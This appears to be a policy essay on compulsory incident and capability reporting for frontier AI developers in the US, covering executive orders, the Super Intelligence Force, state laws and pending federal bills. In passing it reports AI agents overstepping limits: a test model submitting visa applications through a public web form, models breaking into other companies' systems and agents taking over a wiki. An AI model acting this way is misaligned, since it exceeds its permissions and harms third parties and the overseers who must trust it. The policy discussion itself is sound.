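The federal government had a compulsory reporting scheme for about a year. President Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of the most powerful models. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct parts of the economy for national defence. By January 2024, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024), developers had begun to report safety test results and other information before release. Mobile World Live's *US sets AI safety test rules* adds that they had to report large computing clusters, and that the department proposed making cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models.

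If the scheme had lasted, it would have brought together two of the best indicators, compute and test results, in one office. The public would have seen little of either, since the department wouldn't even name the companies involved. The duty lost its basis when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which required no court ruling or legislative vote.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous and to consider withholding some grants. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports objections from governors of both parties, including Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who argued that an executive order can't block states. New York and Illinois completed their AI laws anyway.

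By June 2026 the administration wanted to see models before release, and Executive Order 14409 set up the voluntary 30-day review. Just Security explains that the review had to be voluntary because a binding permit system would need authority from Congress, and the order invoked none. The government's later dealings with AI companies looked less voluntary. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the government used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market for a time and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

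The order also called for a framework for testing new models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the White House shared a draft with the leading developers in late July. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The article considers the framework "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, also uses the phrase "de facto licensing" and lists what remains unknown: which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether developers can still share models with foreign governments.

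The label is fair if companies believe that refusing will prevent them from releasing a model, and events in June gave them reason to believe this. The secrecy matters more than the label for measuring testing, because outsiders can't tell whether a model released on schedule passed a test, had the test waived by officials, or fell outside the framework.

Voluntary promises cover some of what laws do not. On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can find problems even if nobody is obliged to act on them, so Common Dreams' opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* goes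 too far in calling this kind of self-regulation tantamount to none. But signatories can leave at any time, and the accord does not bind other developers.

Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems. The Force told companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

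UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* relays the Force's position that reporting is a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but notes that nobody has specified how the government will check compliance or punish a failure to report. The Force's demand is therefore broader than the state laws, which define incidents narrowly, but lacks their penalties. For instance, Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August and one more in May. Nobody was hurt and the department processed none of the applications, so the episode almost certainly falls outside SB 53's definition of a critical incident. The Force wants to hear about such episodes but has no stated means of making a less willing company report them.

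### Bills waiting for the new Congress

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It grew out of a 269-page draft they published in June. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviewers. A new official in the Commerce Department would license the reviewers, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

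The main dispute over the June draft is about its proposal to override, for three years, state laws on how companies develop models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, among the draft's opponents, and two technology trade associations among its supporters. Overriding the state laws would replace three reporting offices with one, which would make the figures easier to compare. It would also send all the reports to a federal government that has already abandoned one reporting scheme.

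Trahan is now rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and have it audited. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. A separate bipartisan group, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, has released an outline of a SAFE AI bill.

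Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a testing framework but leave incident reports voluntary. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced in September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on how organisations can find and track agents and verify who built them. This would improve companies' internal records but not require anyone to send them to the government.

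Any of these could pass Congress and still be vetoed. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives from January. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, so a bill that Trump opposed would need at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. The article reports signs of such majorities for mandatory incident reporting, but says they are less clear than the support for export controls on chips. Incident reporting therefore has better prospects than the rest of the agenda, and the states will probably remain the only American governments with binding rules for some time.

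### The argument for making developers report

The case for compulsory reporting rests on three premises:

1. Only developers hold the information that governments need.
2. Developers disclose it selectively and can stop whenever they like.
3. A public agency can understand what it receives and keep it safe.

If all three are true, asking politely will not produce the information, and requiring it will do some good.

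Outsiders can learn a lot without the developers' help by measuring data centres from above, testing released models and reading company filings. Developers also let the government test models before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have done this with CAISI since 2024. It favours a plan in which laboratories would share models with new abilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. But all of these methods depend on something leaving the company or being about to leave it. They don't show what the chips in a known data centre are doing, how many unreleased models a company uses, or what its agents did last week. Outsiders therefore depend on developers mainly for information about internal activity, which is a good reason to keep a reporting law short.

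Companies will answer that information only they hold is valuable because others don't have it. The state laws protect trade secrets by letting developers redact what they publish. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. This protects secrets well, but officials don't see the full text unless they seek it out. It would be better for developers to send the complete document to the agency and publish the redacted one. Many useful figures also wouldn't help a rival build a better model, such as how many unreleased models a company has or what share of its agents' activity it monitors.

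The objection that regulation burdens small developers is weaker against these laws, because they apply only to companies that train a very large model, and most of their duties apply only to companies with more than half a billion dollars in revenue. The objection will get stronger as the number of models above 10^26 FLOP grows from a handful to 200. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The revenue exemption already covers companies such as Safe Superintelligence, which has little revenue but may have large ambitions. Registering would take such a company an afternoon, so there is little reason to tie that duty to revenue.

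Voluntary disclosure has gone better this year than a sceptic might expect, with OpenAI and Anthropic both publishing embarrassing accounts of break-ins by their own models. A law requiring such accounts could make them worse, because lawyers who know that a report may lead to a penalty will write the shortest one that complies. Keeping reports confidential answers only part of this serious objection. However, OpenAI published its account after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and Anthropic followed nine days after OpenAI. OpenAI apparently kept quiet for months about the wiki its agents took over. Developers have also stopped publishing figures they once gave freely, such as their models' size. A law sets a minimum and doesn't prevent anyone from disclosing more.

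Some developers may argue that forcing them to speak violates the First Amendment. A similar argument succeeded in 2024, when a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X in *X Corp. v. Bonta* against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought the law forced companies to state opinions on controversial subjects. A requirement to report confidentially that an AI agent broke into another company should be easier to defend, because such a report states facts, much like the accident reports that other industries file. The duty to publish a framework is more open to challenge, because a company has to explain in public how it judges catastrophic risks. SB 53 lets companies write their own frameworks, which helps, but no court ruling settles the question. A law that let officials forbid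 a release would raise harder problems, and would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge.

The premise about the agency is the weakest. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who now works at OpenAI, wrote in June, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, that nobody he knew in the administration had experience with frontier AI. Officials had hired someone with that experience to run CAISI but fired him within days, and the remaining staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the crisis over Anthropic's models. Such an agency would oversee Ball's employer, but he also thinks the government is right to worry about catastrophic risks, so he isn't simply making excuses for less oversight. Governments can hire experts, and someone who co-wrote the Carnegie report now works at the California emergency office that receives the incident reports.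 Illinois will rely on auditors for some of the expertise it needs, but few people are qualified for that work, and developers want to hire most of them.

Reports can also leak. A file of unpatched weaknesses in several companies' systems would be valuable to criminals and foreign spies. New York's office may pass reports to other government bodies at its discretion, and each copy adds to the risk. If every office holding the file had a 2% chance of a serious leak each year, one office would have about a 10% chance of leaking it over five years, and five offices would have about a 40% chance of at least one leak. This risk is a reason to have one recipient and to leave technical details out of reports until a weakness is fixed, but it is only a weak reason not to report how many models a company has.

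Critics on both the left and the right worry about political misuse. The James Madison Institute predicts that any regulatory choke point will become a tool of whichever administration inherits it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the June action against Anthropic was arbitrary. The action apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, and there was no formal test or agreed threshold. Because the government was already at odds with Anthropic, Transformer couldn't tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. If an honest report can lead to a shutdown, sensible companies will report as little as they can.

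However, the government did all this without a reporting law, and the lack of one left officials with more discretion. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, export rules were a strained fit for what the Commerce Department did. A good statute would separate the office that receives reports from the one that can stop a model. The three state laws do this in effect, because they provide for fines and publicity but not for halting a release. The FRONTIER Act would put both functions in the Commerce Department.

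Anthropic has proposed another safeguard in a draft federal bill. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, DC, and only over a near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

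A judge is a sensible protection against political misuse, but a company that writes its own rules also illustrates the danger of capture. Because these laws mostly spare small companies, large companies seem unlikely to support costly rules in order to crush small rivals, which is the usual fear. They are more likely to shape the definitions until little of what they do counts. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents disclosed so far reached $1 billion in damage or caused widespread deaths. People also move between the two sides. Besides the author now at the emergency office, one contributor to the Carnegie report has gone to Anthropic and another, Ball, to OpenAI. This doesn't discredit the report, but it is a reason to have definitions written in public and reviewed by people with nothing to gain from them.

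### A test case: disclosing research automation

On 26 October Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. According to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the aim is to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in that work while the Super Intelligence Force decides how to deal with developers. The use of AI to develop models supports the argument for compulsory reporting better than almost any other subject, but it also shows where that argument is weakest.

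Nobody outside a developer can measure research automation, and even METR had to work inside Anthropic to estimate the automation's effect. Most of what the public knows comes from figures that the companies chose to publish, and Anthropic could stop publishing its index at any time. The first two premises are almost certainly true.

Whether an agency could understand the figures depends on how a disclosure rule defines them. Suppose two companies each have 100 research tasks in a month. AI leads 30 of them, which take an hour each, and people lead the other 70, which take five hours each. If one company counts tasks and the other counts hours, the first will report that AI leads 30% of its research and the second will report 8%. An official who compared the reports would conclude that one company was almost four times as automated as the other, even though they are identical. The rule would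 have to specify the unit, the list of tasks and who rates them. The choice of rater matters because Claude rated its own contribution to Anthropic's index.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle to reporting this activity than to reporting incidents. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued that the details METR saw could help others go faster. That is a fair concern about which methods work and where the bottlenecks are. The share of work that AI leads, how often people have to step in, and the share of compute that goes to internal agents reveal much less. Companies could report these figures confidentially to an agency every quarter, and the agency could publish industry totals. With only a handful of companies reporting, however, each could subtract its own figure from the total and guess at its rivals' figures, so the agency might have to publish ranges or wait a year before publishing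 totals.

Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer, because there is no agreement on what officials should do with the reported figures. If a company reports that AI leads 60% of its research, a nervous administration could treat that as a reason to intervene, and a reckless one could treat it as a national achievement. Congress could limit the first danger by requiring that the reports be used only for information until it sets a threshold for intervention by law. The reports would also give Congress the data it now lacks for choosing that threshold.

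Trying out the proposal may not require Congress to act. SB 53 already requires large developers to summarise any assessment they do of catastrophic risks from internal use, though it doesn't specify any measure of automation. The RAISE Act goes further by letting New York's new office consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could use this power to ask for two or three standard figures on research automation, and developers could challenge the request in court. It could start soon after the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, probably long before Congress could pass a federal bill over a veto.
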